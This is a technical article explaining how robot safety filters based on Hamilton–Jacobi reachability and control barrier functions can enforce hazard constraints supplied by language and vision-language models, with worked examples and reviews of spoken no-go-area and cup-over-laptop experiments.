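# Turning language-model hazard judgments into constraints for reachability and barrier safety filters

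## Safety filters and the constraint they must be given

A safety filter is a module that checks each action a robot's controller proposes and changes the action only when it would risk violating a stated constraint. The filter works the same way whether the controller is a motion planner, a neural network or a person with a joystick. Control engineers can prove that a robot with such a filter will never enter a forbidden set of states if it starts in a safe condition and moves as its model predicts. However, someone must first specify the forbidden set, and in robotics that set usually describes collisions.

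A robot arm carries a full cup of water across a desk, passing over an open laptop. A filter that forbids only collisions allows this motion because the arm touches nothing, although a spill could ruin the computer. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares this with carrying a dry sponge along the same path. The space above the laptop is equally empty in both cases, but carrying the sponge through it is harmless. *Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation* (Lee, Guo and Kavraki, 2026) adds a shelf between the cup and the laptop, which also lowers the risk. A rule such as "keep the water away from the space above the laptop" is called a semantic constraint because it depends on what things are or mean, and not only on where they are.

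Writing such a rule by hand for every pair of household objects is tedious. Since 2024, several research groups have used large language models, which read and write text, and vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and return text, labels or regions, to supply the rules. However, a filter cannot use a rule written as a sentence, because it accepts constraints only in a particular mathematical form.

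### States, failure sets and margins

The filter works on the robot's state, the list of numbers that an engineer needs in order to predict its motion. For a wheeled robot these might be position, heading and speed. The dynamics give the state's rate of change:

ẋ = f(x, u, w)

Here x is the state, the dot marks a rate of change, u is the action (such as a motor command) and w is the disturbance, which covers whatever the engineer cannot control or did not model. Santos, Li and colleagues (2024) give wind and unmodelled tyre friction as examples in *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*. The engineer bounds the size of w but does not predict it. The nominal controller is the task controller or policy whose actions the filter checks, and u₀ is the action this controller proposes.

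The failure set contains the states that the robot must never enter. A filter needs this set as a margin function g(x), which is positive outside the set and zero or negative inside it. Usually g is the distance in metres to the set's boundary, with a minus sign when the robot is inside.

The true failure set contains the states that people would judge harmful. Santos and colleagues place it "in the human's mind". The inferred failure set is the system's estimate of that set, computed from its map, its camera images and anything people have told it.

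For some harms, nobody has a good formula for g. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) discusses a robot arm that pulls up on an open bag of sweets. The failure is a spill, and no simple distance measures how close the robot is to causing one. The example also shows why checking only the present state is too weak. After a hard enough yank at the bottom of the bag, slowing down or turning the bag no longer prevents a spill, even though the sweets may not have reached the table yet.

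### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Hamilton–Jacobi (HJ) reachability computes every state from which the robot can no longer be sure of avoiding the failure set. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) explains it as a game between two players. One player chooses the control to steer away from the failure set, while the other chooses the disturbance to steer towards it. In the paper's aircraft example, the failure set contains all the positions in which two planes are within five miles of each other. One plane's steering is the control and the other's is the disturbance.

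The disturbance player may respond at every instant to what the control player has just chosen. Wind does not react to the robot in this way, but the assumption is made because the guarantee has to cover every gust within the bound, including the worst one for whatever action the robot picks.

As it stands the game has a yes-or-no outcome: the robot enters the failure set or it does not. Bansal and colleagues replace that outcome with a number, which a computer can handle more easily. The value function V(x) is the smallest future margin the robot can secure from state x by acting as safely as possible against the worst disturbance:

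V(x) = max over controls, min over disturbances, of the smallest g along the path from x

Where V(x) is positive, the robot can stay out of the failure set under any disturbance within the bound. The states where V(x) is zero or negative form the backward reachable tube, which contains the failure set and the surrounding states from which the robot can no longer guarantee avoiding it. For a mobile robot, *Learning Maximal Safe Sets Using Hypernetworks for MPC-based Local Trajectory Planning* (2024) describes the tube as a region around obstacles where collision is inevitable, for instance because the braking distance is too long or the steering too limited.

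A computer finds V by working backwards in time. It lays a grid over the possible states and first sets V equal to g at every grid point, which is the right answer for a robot with no time left to move. Then it repeats one update:

V(x) ← min { g(x), max over u of min over w of V(x′) }

where x′ is the state one short time step later. The max-min part brings back to x the best value that the robot can secure after its next move. The outer minimum makes sure that a failure along the way still counts: a robot that drives through a spill and out the other side has driven through the spill. Once further updates change nothing, V covers the whole future. In continuous time the update becomes a partial differential inequality, and the names Hamilton and Jacobi come from there.

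A robot that drives straight at a spill makes a good worked example, since the answer fits on one line. Let d be its distance from the spill's edge, v its speed and a its maximum braking, and leave disturbances out for the moment. The margin is g = d. The robot can do no better than brake fully, which stops it after v²/2a metres, so

V = d − v²/2a

and the robot is doomed when d is at most v²/2a. At 1 m/s with braking of 1 m/s² that distance is 0.5 m. At 2 m/s it is 2 m.

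The backward sweep computes this result step by step. For a robot 0.4 m from the spill and moving toward it at 1 m/s, the current margin is 0.4 m. Once the sweep has covered 0.2 seconds of full braking, V has dropped to 0.22 m. At half a second it is 0.025 m, still positive. At one second it is −0.1 m, and it stays there because the robot has stopped 10 cm inside the spill. A sweep that covered only half a second would wrongly classify the starting state as safe.

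The running example in *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* (Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) is nearly the same system, with a forbidden strip of positions and an acceleration limit of 1. Speed has the same effect in richer models. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) computed the safe states of a car on a race track, using a five-number state, and the safe region shrank inwards from the track's edges as the car went faster.

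Disturbances make the tube larger. Suppose a slippery floor can reduce braking by up to 0.2 m/s². In the worst case, 0.8 m/s² remains, and the stopping distance from 1 m/s grows from 0.5 m to 0.625 m. The robot has to allow for the longer distance even on a dry patch, because V is computed for the worst floor within the bound.

The filter derived from V passes the nominal action through unchanged while V(x) is positive. At the edge of the tube, it switches to the safest action, the one that does most to raise V under the worst disturbance. In the braking example, that action is full braking. Santos and colleagues switch when V is slightly above zero to allow for network and motor delays.

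This rule gives the nominal controller as much freedom as any safe rule could, but it intervenes abruptly, and Wang and colleagues warn of jittery motion when a controller keeps pushing towards the edge of the safe set. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) tested 83 people in a car-racing simulator, comparing a last-moment override with a filter that gradually adjusted the driver's steering and pedals. The gradual filter gave drivers a greater sense of control, comfort and satisfaction, and was at least as robust.

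HJ reachability also takes a lot of computation, because the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 100 points per variable, the braking robot would need ten thousand points and the five-variable race car would need ten billion. Engineers therefore tend to compute V before the robot starts work, or train a neural network to approximate it.

### Control barrier functions

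A control barrier function (CBF) yields the gradual kind of correction, and it needs no sweep over the whole future, provided that an engineer can find a suitable function in the first place. It is a margin function h(x) with a limit on how fast it may fall:

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α h(x)

The constant α is positive and has units of "per second". The general theory allows any strictly increasing function of h that is zero at zero in place of αh. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but the permitted rate of decrease falls to zero as the margin nears zero. A margin that always shrinks as fast as permitted decays exponentially, as h(0)e^(−αt), so it never reaches zero. The set of states with positive margin is therefore forward invariant, meaning a robot that starts in the set stays in it.

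*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to Nagumo, who worked out in the 1940s the condition for a system to stay inside a set. The margin must not decrease at the set's boundary. Some later versions required that the margin not decrease anywhere in the set, which is safe but far too strict, since a robot could then never move closer to any hazard than it already is. The term αh relaxes this by letting the margin decrease inside the set, at a rate of at most αh. If noise or a modelling error pushes the robot out of the safe set, a controller that obeys the inequality on both sides of the boundary also drives it back.

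To use the inequality, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every control cycle:

minimise ‖u − u₀‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α h(x)

The solution is the permitted action nearest to the nominal controller's proposal, and the filter leaves the proposal unchanged if it already satisfies the inequality. When the action u enters the dynamics linearly, the constraint is linear in u and the problem is a quadratic program, a standard type that computers solve in real time. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) demonstrated the method on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping.

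Now take the spill again, but with a robot that sets its velocity directly, so that u is its approach speed. With h = d, the margin changes at the rate −u and the rule becomes

u ≤ αd

With α at 1 per second, the robot may approach at 0.5 m/s from 0.5 m away and at 0.1 m/s from 0.1 m away. The quadratic program's solution here is the smaller of u₀ and αd. Drivers use much the same rule when they keep a time gap. In the cruise-control example of Ames and colleagues, the barrier function is D − τv, where D is the distance to the car ahead, τ is the minimum time gap and v is the speed. It is positive when the speed is below D/τ.

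The simple rule runs into trouble when the robot controls its acceleration and not its velocity. The distance d then changes at the rate −v, an expression that contains no action, so at the moment when v turns out to be too high the filter has nothing to adjust. Ames and colleagues deal with this by constraining the margin together with its rates of change. Another remedy is to put the stopping distance into the margin, h = d − v²/2a, which is the value function from before. Working through the inequality, with u now the acceleration towards the spill, gives

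u ≤ a(αh/v − 1)

The table compares this limit with the HJ switching rule for a robot moving at 1 m/s, with a = 1 m/s² and α = 1 s⁻¹.

| Distance to spill | HJ switching rule | Barrier rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | No restriction | Accelerate at up to 0.5 m/s² |
| 1.5 m | No restriction | Hold speed or slow down |
| 1.0 m | No restriction | Brake at 0.5 m/s² or more |
| 0.75 m | No restriction | Brake at 0.75 m/s² or more |
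| 0.5 m | Brake at 1 m/s² | Brake at 1 m/s² |

Both rules protect the same set of states, but the barrier rule starts intervening earlier and builds up. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in an emergency-braking simulation in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They wrote the barrier as d − kv² and varied k. At k = 0.05 the barrier matched the HJ function for their vehicle, and the barrier rule still slowed the vehicle before it neared the edge of the safe set. At k = 0.5 the safe set was smaller and the vehicle braked at once.

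So the choice of h matters a good deal, but there is no general method for constructing it. A valid barrier function often protects a smaller region than the largest one possible. Oh and colleagues point out that a sufficiently smooth HJ value function is a barrier function for the largest safe set, so HJ reachability can supply h. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) combines the two methods in one function. Its example is again a robot with a position and a velocity, now with a disturbance of up to 0.2 added to the velocity. The robot stays in the safe set even under the worst disturbance.

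### Predictive filters

A predictive filter looks for a safe plan at every control step instead of computing the safe set in advance. In *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018), the filter simulates the robot a fixed number of steps ahead and searches for a sequence of actions that respects every constraint and ends in a set of states the engineer already knows to be safe. Among these sequences, it picks the one whose first action is closest to the proposed action, carries out that first action, and searches again at the next step. If the search fails, the robot follows the rest of the last plan that worked, which still ends in a safe state. For the robot near the spill, the safe ending is standing still on dry floor. At 1 m/s with braking of 1 m/s², the robot takes one second to stop, so the simulation must cover at least one second.

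Much of the safety comes from requiring the plan to end in a safe state. Yang, Zheng and colleagues also tried controllers that checked the constraint over only a few steps, with no requirement on the final state, and some of these crashed from states that a careful driver could have survived. When the controllers checked ten steps, the states they handled nearly matched the largest safe set.

These plans depend heavily on the model. The full 2018 method tightens the constraints along the plan to leave room for the growing range of possible states around the predicted path, and it guarantees safety only with a chosen probability. In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn that even minor deviations from the model can make such a filter fail. They add a second planning problem that always has a solution and leads the robot back to states where the original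 filter works.

### Guarantees about the supplied set

All these methods take the failure set as an input. HJ reachability begins by setting V equal to g. The designer of a barrier function chooses h so that its positive region lies outside the failure set, and a predictive filter checks each simulated state against the same boundary. If g measures only the distance to solid objects, each of these filters will let the arm carry the cup over the laptop without any error in the proof, provided that the arm has room to stop before it hits anything. Both g and V are positive along the whole path, a barrier built on g does not slow the arm over the keyboard, and the predictive search finds an acceptable plan at once.

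The theorem concerns the inferred failure set. It extends to the true failure set only if the inferred set contains all of it and the information arrives while the robot is still outside the resulting tube. Control theorists acknowledge this limitation. Nakamura and colleagues describe the usual procedure: a domain expert specifies the failure set, and reachability analysis computes the rest. Santos and colleagues criticise standard methods for assuming that the set is perfectly specified in advance. Oh and colleagues treat the set as part of the robot's stated operating conditions, which they liken to a social contract between the operator, the public and policymakers. That description seems fair for a race track, where everyone agrees on where the edge is, but it fits a kitchen less well because the relevant boundaries change with what the robot is holding.

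### Judging, grounding and enforcing

Turning a language model's hazard judgment into a constraint takes three stages. Judging determines what is hazardous. Brunke and colleagues give a language model the names of the held object and an object in the scene. For "cup of water" and "laptop", it returns "above" as an unsafe relation. Grounding finds where the objects and regions in the verbal constraint are in physical space. Their system finds the laptop's points in a three-dimensional map and extends them upwards to form a forbidden region. Enforcing turns this region into a margin function and runs the filter on it, here with a CBF.

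The stages can fail independently. The language model may not identify the laptop as a hazard, or it may do so correctly while the map places the laptop ten centimetres too far left. Even if both are right, the arm may be moving too fast to stop. Reachability and barrier proofs cover only the enforcement stage.

Systems can also divide the stages differently between people and models. In Santos and colleagues' system, a person judges the hazard and tells the robot what to avoid, such as the area inside some caution tape, and the VLM only has to find that area in the camera image. Lee and colleagues have a model judge how risky each direction around an object is, and they ground the answer in a three-dimensional grid. They then pass the result to a motion planner as a cost, which the planner weighs against its other motion objectives, so it may accept some risk to avoid a long detour. A safety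 filter treats the forbidden region as a hard limit, so it needs a definite boundary from the grounding stage.

The stages also run at different speeds. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, survey control systems that contain language models and recommend keeping the model as a slow supervisor that revises goals and constraints every few seconds or minutes. A fast inner loop with its own guarantees acts every few milliseconds, using the last constraints it received.

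## Spoken no-go areas enforced by Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

A robot that maps a building will find the walls and furniture, but floor behind caution tape can look like free space. Santos and colleagues built a system that lets a person add such an area to the failure set while the robot is driving. The person says "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape", a vision-language model finds the area in the camera image, and HJ reachability keeps the robot out of it. Santos and colleagues released the work in 2024 and presented it at ICRA, a robotics conference, in 2025.

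### From a sentence to a region of floor

A SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping) program builds the robot's starting map from its sensor readings and marks which parts of the floor are occupied. The occupied parts form the first failure set, and a reachability computation produces the first value function before the robot sets off.

When the person speaks, the system passes the current camera image and all the commands so far to OWLv2, a model that draws boxes around things described in free text. The camera also measures depth, so each pixel inside a box corresponds to a point in space. For example, if the camera's focal length is 600 pixels and a pixel lies 150 columns to the right of the image centre at a depth of 2 m, the point is 2 × 150/600 = 0.5 m to the right of the camera's axis. The system then uses the robot's position and heading to place the point on the map, ignoring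 its height so that it lies on the floor.

The resulting region R joins the failure set. In terms of the margin function,

g_new(x) = min { g_old(x), g_R(x) }

so the robot has to stay clear of the old obstacles and the new region alike.

The region only roughly matches what the person meant. A box is an upright rectangle in the image, but a rug seen from a low camera looks slanted, so the box also includes floor beside the rug and perhaps some of the wall behind it. Santos and colleagues acknowledge that boxes cover too much and suggest tracing the object's outline instead. They also discard pixels beyond a set distance from the robot to avoid marking distant free floor as an obstacle. These errors can build up because the update rule only adds regions. A bad box from one image stays in the failure set after better images arrive, and the forbidden area remains after someone takes the tape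 down.

OWLv2 finds the objects named in its text input but does not judge which are hazardous. Minderer, Gritsenko and Houlsby (2023) explain in *Scaling Open-Vocabulary Object Detection* that a detector of this family first finds objects of any kind and then scores each one against the input text. To train OWLv2, they had an older detector draw boxes on web images, using phrases from the accompanying text as labels. This training teaches the model to match phrases to parts of images, and nothing in it concerns harm. The robot will therefore drive over a rug that nobody mentions, and the system will protect a wrongly named object as firmly as the right one.

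### Recomputing the tube from the previous one

When the margin function changes, the value function must be recomputed. Santos and colleagues use a warm start, beginning the backward sweep from the existing value function instead of from g. A new patch of forbidden floor should change V mostly nearby, so most of the old values are already right.

The robot in the earlier example is 0.4 m from a spill, moving towards it at 1 m/s and able to brake at 1 m/s². If nobody has mentioned the spill yet and the nearest known obstacle is a wall 3.4 m ahead, the old value is 2.9 m, because the robot needs 0.5 m to stop. Once the spill is added to the failure set, the first update cuts the value to the new margin, 0.4 m. The rest of the sweep lowers it to −0.1 m, as before.

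A fresh start would have gone through the same values at this state, so the warm start saves nothing here. It saves computation where the spill makes no difference, such as on the far side of the building, because the old values there are already final and a fresh start would have to compute them again.

Herbert and colleagues proved when this shortcut gives the right answer. Their proof uses the fact that if one value function is nowhere higher than another, applying the same update to both preserves that ordering.

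- A warm start never ends up less cautious than a fresh start. A fresh start begins at g, and the first update of a warm start cuts V down to g wherever it was higher. From then on, the warm-started values cannot overtake the fresh ones.
- A warm start that begins at or above the correct answer ends exactly there. Further updates leave the correct answer unchanged, so values that start above it cannot fall below it. By the first result they cannot finish above it either.

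Adding a forbidden region can lower the correct values but never raise them, so the old value function lies at or above the new one. Warm-starting from the old function is therefore exact for the inferred failure set, up to the precision of the grid.

When the failure set shrinks, the old values lie at or below the correct ones, and the sweep may fail to raise all of them. The robot then stays safe but avoids more floor than it needs to. Herbert and colleagues found it hard to produce a bad case. In one, they started from a function that sloped the wrong way everywhere, and the computed tube grew to fill the whole state space. When they started from randomly placed circles, the computation still converged to the correct answer.

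The time saved by a warm start can be small. In their test with a growing failure set, a warm start took 109 steps and 6.0 seconds, compared with 115 steps and 6.4 seconds when starting afresh. With a shrinking set, the warm start was slower, taking 9.3 seconds instead of 6.0.

Skipping unaffected grid points can save much more time. In *An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments*, Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues (2019) list the points where the map has changed, together with their neighbours, and update only those. Their method drops a point once its value stops changing, adds the neighbours of the points that remain, and finishes when the list is empty. In one set of simulated runs with a camera, a full computation took 45.7 seconds on average, a warm start over the whole grid took 26.3 seconds, and the local update took 0.6 seconds.

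In Bajcsy and colleagues' use of the warm start, the robot treats all unseen floor as an obstacle, so each new observation can only free up space. An out-of-date tube is then too large, and the robot can safely keep using it until the update finishes. A spoken constraint instead forbids floor that was previously allowed, so the out-of-date tube is too small. By Herbert and colleagues' second argument, the values also stay at or above the correct ones throughout the sweep, so stopping early may still leave the tube too small. The filter can guarantee protection from the new hazard only when the sweep has finished.

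### Planner and filter, with and without language

Santos and colleagues tested the system on a simulated wheeled robot whose state is its position on the floor and its heading. The robot sets its speed, between 0.1 and 1 m/s, and its turning rate, up to 1 radian per second. The disturbance can push it at up to 0.1 m/s along each floor axis.

These limits determine how far the tube extends beyond a forbidden area. A robot heading directly at a long, straight edge is safest if it slows to 0.1 m/s and turns as sharply as it can. A quarter turn takes about 1.6 seconds, during which the robot advances 0.1 m by its own motion and the worst disturbance pushes it another 0.16 m. The tube therefore extends about 0.26 m beyond the edge for a robot with that heading, and less for one already turning away.

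The simulations used two homes. The first had a living room with a floor mat and weights in one corner, and the command was "Avoid the free weights area". The second had a rug in the middle of a hallway, and the command was "Don't drive over the rug". The person gave the command at the start of each run. The SLAM map treated both the mat and the rug as free space because shape alone does not distinguish them from ordinary floor.

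The nominal controller was a planner that simulates many random action sequences and favours those with a low penalty. The penalty grows with distance from the goal, and entering an obstacle adds a large amount to it. Santos and colleagues ran this planner with and without the safety filter, and with and without the regions from language. The table gives the average distance penalty along each run (lower is better) and the share of time the filter overrode the planner.

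| Method | Living room: cost | Living room: filter active | Hallway: cost | Hallway: filter active | Respected all constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, map only | 1.83 | – | 3.39 | – | No |
| Filter, map only | 1.95 | 0% | 3.40 | 12.37% | No |
| Planner with language | Collision | – | 3.19 | – | No |
| Filter with language | 2.10 | 23.83% | 4.06 | 61.67% | Yes |

The two map-only methods reached the goal without hitting anything, but they drove through the areas the person wanted protected. This was to be expected, since neither method had any information about those areas.

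The planner with language is the more interesting comparison because it had the same regions as the successful system. In the living room it found no way around the workout area and collided. In the hallway it slowed, found no other route, and drove over the rug. This planner treats an obstacle only as a penalty, however large, and its predictions leave out the disturbance that the filter allows for. A planner that stayed farther from obstacles might have done better, but the experiments did not include one.

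The filter succeeded but made the robot less efficient. In the hallway it was in control for well over half of the run, although it is supposed to step in only at the edge of danger. The planner kept steering towards the forbidden region, and the filter kept turning the robot away. The filter's actions are chosen only to raise the safety value, not to reach the goal. The robot did reach its goal in these runs, but the method does not guarantee this. Santos and colleagues suggest a version of reachability that also requires the robot to reach its goal.

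They then tested the caution-tape command on a LoCoBot, a small wheeled research robot, at a top speed of 0.5 m/s. This test compared three methods, omitting the map-only filter. The map-only planner cut through the taped area and reached the goal in 17.6 seconds. The planner with language steered around the tape but hit a physical obstacle. The filter with language avoided both the tape and physical obstacles and reached the goal in 26.2 seconds, overriding the planner 29.37% of the time.

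The evidence is therefore consistent but limited. It comes from two simulated homes and one measured scene on the real robot, with a fixed start and goal in each. Santos and colleagues report a yes or no for each method in each scene, not a success rate over repeated runs. A system that failed one run in five would still succeed three times in a row about half the time. Santos and colleagues also filmed hardware demonstrations, including a coffee spill alongside the tape and a scene with dog toys and laundry, but published no measurements for these.

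### How wording changes the region

People describe the same place in different ways, so Santos and colleagues also varied the wording of the command and compared the final inferred failure set with the true one from the simulator. In the living room, they asked the robot to avoid the "floormat and weights", the "free weights area", the "workout room" or the "exercise station". In the hallway, they used "carpet", "rug", "expensive rug" and "rug in the hallway".

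One of the two measures was the area of the inferred set divided by the area of the true set. This ratio was 0.83 for "floormat and weights" and rose as the wording became vaguer, reaching 4.04 for "exercise station", when the system marked most of the room as forbidden. All four hallway wordings gave ratios fairly close to 1.

A robot that avoids four times as much floor as it should may be unable to reach its goal. In *From Words to Safety*, Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025) rebuilt the perception step as a baseline for their own system and report that its regions were often so large that the robot ran out of time. For safety, a ratio below 1 is more worrying than one of 4.04. A ratio of 0.83 means that at least 17% of the area the robot should avoid was missing from the inferred set, and the reachability guarantee does not cover the missing part.

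The second measure was the area where the two sets overlap, divided by the total area they cover together. It equals 1 for a perfect match, and it was low in both homes. The area ratio can miss a poor match. For example, if the system infers a square of the right size but places it half a width too far to one side, the area ratio is 1 but the overlap score is only one third.

Santos and colleagues attribute the low scores to the distance cut-off, which leaves out the far parts of a region. They found that this did little harm, since the robot mostly needs accurate boundaries nearby. But the cut-off can only partly explain the low score in the hallway. If the inferred area is about the right size but overlaps poorly with the true area, the system must have wrongly included about as much floor as it left out. The boxes are a likely source of this error because they include floor around the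 object.

*LexiDet-OVD* (Thakur and Singhal, 2026), a later test of object detectors, helps to separate vague wording from synonyms. Thakur and Singhal gave four detectors different names for the same objects, such as "bicycle", "bike" and "bicycles", and scored their accuracy out of 100. OWLv2 was the steadiest, with a gap of about 5 points between the best and worst wordings. Grounding DINO had gaps of 23 and 30 points on the two image collections used in the test. Thakur and Singhal kept broader terms such as "vehicle" apart from the synonyms, because a detector asked to find a "vehicle" is correct to mark every vehicle.

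By that standard, "rug" and "carpet" are near-synonyms, and the steady hallway results fit OWLv2's record. "Exercise station" is closer to "vehicle" because it could reasonably mean the mat, the weights or the whole end of the room. A better detector would not determine which of these the person meant, and the robot had no way to ask them.

Small changes in wording can also prevent a constraint from being added. In one of Thakur and Singhal's examples, OWL-ViT, the model on which OWLv2 builds, drew the same box for "human" and "person", but its confidence was 0.087 for "human" and 0.199 for "person". With a cut-off of 0.10, only "person" counted as a detection. In a system like Santos and colleagues', a missed detection adds no region, so the filter keeps using the old map.

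### Commands that arrive late

The last simulated test varied the timing of the command. Santos and colleagues waited 6, 9 or 12 seconds after the robot set off in the living room before telling it to avoid the floor mat and weights. Updating the tube took about 3 seconds. The detector and the tube update ran in parallel with the controller, so the robot kept moving under the old filter until the update finished.

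With the command at 9 seconds, the unfiltered planner slowed down but could not turn quickly enough to avoid the mat. The language-based filter kept the robot out after the commands at 6 and 9 seconds. After the command at 12 seconds, the robot entered the forbidden area, and the filter then chose the action that would take it out as fast as possible.

The late failure is consistent with the reachability theorem, which guarantees safety only if the robot is outside the tube when the filter starts to use it. But it shows that the protection depended heavily on the update time. At its top speed of 1 m/s, the simulated robot could travel 3 m while the computer updated the tube, more than ten times the 26 cm that the finished tube adds in front of a straight edge. A spoken warning given when the robot is a metre from the rug may therefore come too late, even though the robot could easily have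 turned away in that distance.

Newer solvers have cut this part of the delay sharply. In *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) computed the tube for a standard problem with three state variables in about 9 milliseconds on a workstation graphics processor. A computer small enough to fit on a robot repeated the computation 66 times a second. Santos and colleagues' robot also has three state variables, so most of their 3 seconds now looks avoidable, although a large house on a fine grid would take longer than the standard problem. Delays in detection and communication would remain, and a later section covers how they affect speed and protection.

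*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) still calls grid-based reachability impractical for a robot that discovers its surroundings as it goes, because each new observation requires a new solution. Weekly and Bayen's timings show that their solver is fast enough to recompute the solution each time for a wheeled robot with three state variables. However, it handles at most four variables, and a robot arm with six or seven joints has more than that even without counting joint speeds.

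## Common-sense rules for held objects enforced by barrier functions

Brunke and colleagues worked with a seven-joint arm, which has too many joints for the grids that Santos and colleagues used. Brunke's group enforces constraints with control barrier functions, which need no grid, and gets the hazard judgment from a language model rather than a person. The preprint appeared in October 2024, and the 2025 journal version added tests in a kitchen.

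### Mapping the table and questioning the model

Before the arm moves, a camera that also measures depth records 50 to 200 images of the scene. A segmentation model divides each image into objects, and the depth readings turn each object into a cloud of points in space. The system merges clouds from different views if they lie in the same place and look alike. It then uses CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a phrase, to pick the best match for each object from a fixed list of categories. An object missing from the list therefore gets the name of something similar.

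The system then sends GPT-4o a short description of the scene, the name of the held object and the name of one scene object, along with some worked examples. The answers take three forms:

- A spatial relation names a place where the held object must not go, such as above, under or around the scene object. The system can handle 12 such relations.
- A behaviour answer is either "caution" or "no caution" for movement near the scene object.
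- A pose answer covers whether the gripper may rotate freely while it holds the object.

For a cup of water and a laptop, the model returns "above", "caution" and "constrained rotation". A dry sponge in the same scene gets no restrictions.

Brunke and colleagues wrote a benchmark of over 50 correct constraints and used it to compare two ways of prompting the model. Using a separate prompt for each pair, instead of one prompt for everything, raised recall (the share of the correct constraints that the model found) from 78% to 99%. It also raised precision (the share of the model's constraints that were correct) from 29% to 60%. At these rates, on a set of exactly 50 correct constraints, the single prompt would miss 11 and add about 95 unnecessary ones, while the separate prompts would miss at most one and add about 33.

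An unnecessary constraint is a better error than a missed one, because it usually causes only a detour, while a missed constraint leaves a hazard unprotected. The researchers wrote the correct answers themselves and adjusted the final prompt until it was accurate enough on their validation data, so accuracy on unfamiliar objects may be lower. In the robot experiments, they asked the model each spatial question several times and took the majority answer. If the model is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time, but voting can't correct an error the model makes every time.

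GPT-4o is now an old model. Lee and colleagues asked three newer models which pairs of objects were risky, and their answers matched human ratings on 27, 28 and 29 of 30 pairs. A later section covers model error rates in more detail.

### The space above a laptop as a barrier

The answer "above" has to become a function of the gripper's position. The system copies the laptop's point cloud and raises the copy to a height beyond the robot's reach. It then fits a single smooth shape around the original points and the raised ones, which gives a column standing on the laptop. The shape is a superquadric, defined by

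g(x, y, z) = ( |x/a₁|^(2/ε₂) + |y/a₂|^(2/ε₂) )^(ε₂/ε₁) + |z/a₃|^(2/ε₁)

The coordinates are measured from the centre of the shape along its own axes. The numbers a₁, a₂ and a₃ are its half-widths in metres. The exponent ε₁ controls how rounded the vertical profile is, and ε₂ controls how rounded the horizontal cross-section is. If both are 1, the shape is an ellipsoid. As both approach 0, it becomes a box. If ε₂ is 1 and ε₁ approaches 0, it becomes an upright cylinder.

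g is below 1 inside the shape, 1 on its surface and above 1 outside (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2021, *Robust and Accurate Superquadric Recovery*). Their fitting method alternates between estimating which points are stray and adjusting the shape to the rest. No single superquadric closely matches an open laptop, so Brunke and colleagues fit one to the keyboard and another to the screen.

The barrier function is then

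h = g − 1

The filter's action u is a list of seven joint velocities. These determine the gripper's velocity through J(q)u, where J(q) is a matrix that the computer works out from the current joint angles q. If ∇h is the gradient of h, the direction and rate of its steepest increase, then h changes at the rate ∇h·J(q)u. This is linear in u, so the filter can solve a quadratic program:

minimise ‖u − u₀‖² + rotation penalty

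subject to ∇h·J(q)u ≥ −α(h) for every forbidden region

Here α is a function that sets how fast h may fall. The program also contains barrier constraints against hitting objects, against the arm hitting itself and against exceeding its joint limits. The filter ran 45 times a second in the journal version and 30 times a second in the preprint. The arm takes velocity commands, so the filter avoids the difficulty with acceleration described earlier, as long as the motors follow the commands closely.

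The "above" column extends through anything between the cup and the laptop, even a shelf that would catch the water, which is one of Lee and colleagues' objections to the method. The constraint also applies to only one point, the position of the gripper. Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety*, note that this point can stay outside a hazardous region while part of the held object is inside. Their system draws a box around the object, checks the box's corners, face centres and middle, and uses the worst value.

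### Caution as a slower approach

The answer "caution" leaves the forbidden region as it is and changes α. To demonstrate the effect, Brunke and colleagues had the robot hold a cup of water near some books and compared

ḣ ≥ −h² (no caution) with ḣ ≥ −¼h² (caution)

The caution level was switched by hand here to keep the spatial constraint the same in both runs. In normal use, the language model sets the level.

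If h starts at h₀ and always falls as fast as the rule permits, it follows h₀/(1 + h₀t) without caution and h₀/(1 + h₀t/4) with caution. Neither ever reaches zero, and the cautious approach takes four times as long to reach any given value. The squared term works only for positive h. Inside the forbidden region, h is negative but h² is still positive, so the inequality would let the gripper go deeper. A filter that has to recover from a violation needs a different function there.

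The permitted speed depends on the fitted shape, because h is not a distance. The table gives the highest permitted speed for a gripper moving straight towards one side of a column, level with the column's centre. The column has a half-width of 20 cm and is either rounded (ε₁ = 1) or box-like (ε₁ = 0.2).

| Distance from column | Rounded, no caution | Rounded, caution | Box-like, no caution | Box-like, caution |
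|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 10 cm/s | 2.6 cm/s | 167 cm/s | 42 cm/s |
| 5 cm | 2.5 cm/s | 0.6 cm/s | 19 cm/s | 4.6 cm/s |
| 1 cm | 0.10 cm/s | 0.03 cm/s | 0.5 cm/s | 0.13 cm/s |

Caution always divides the permitted speed by four. But at 10 cm, the cautious limit for the box-like column is four times the ordinary limit for the rounded one, so the label alone does not determine how slowly the arm will move. The label also has only two levels, while a system covered later adjusts continuously.

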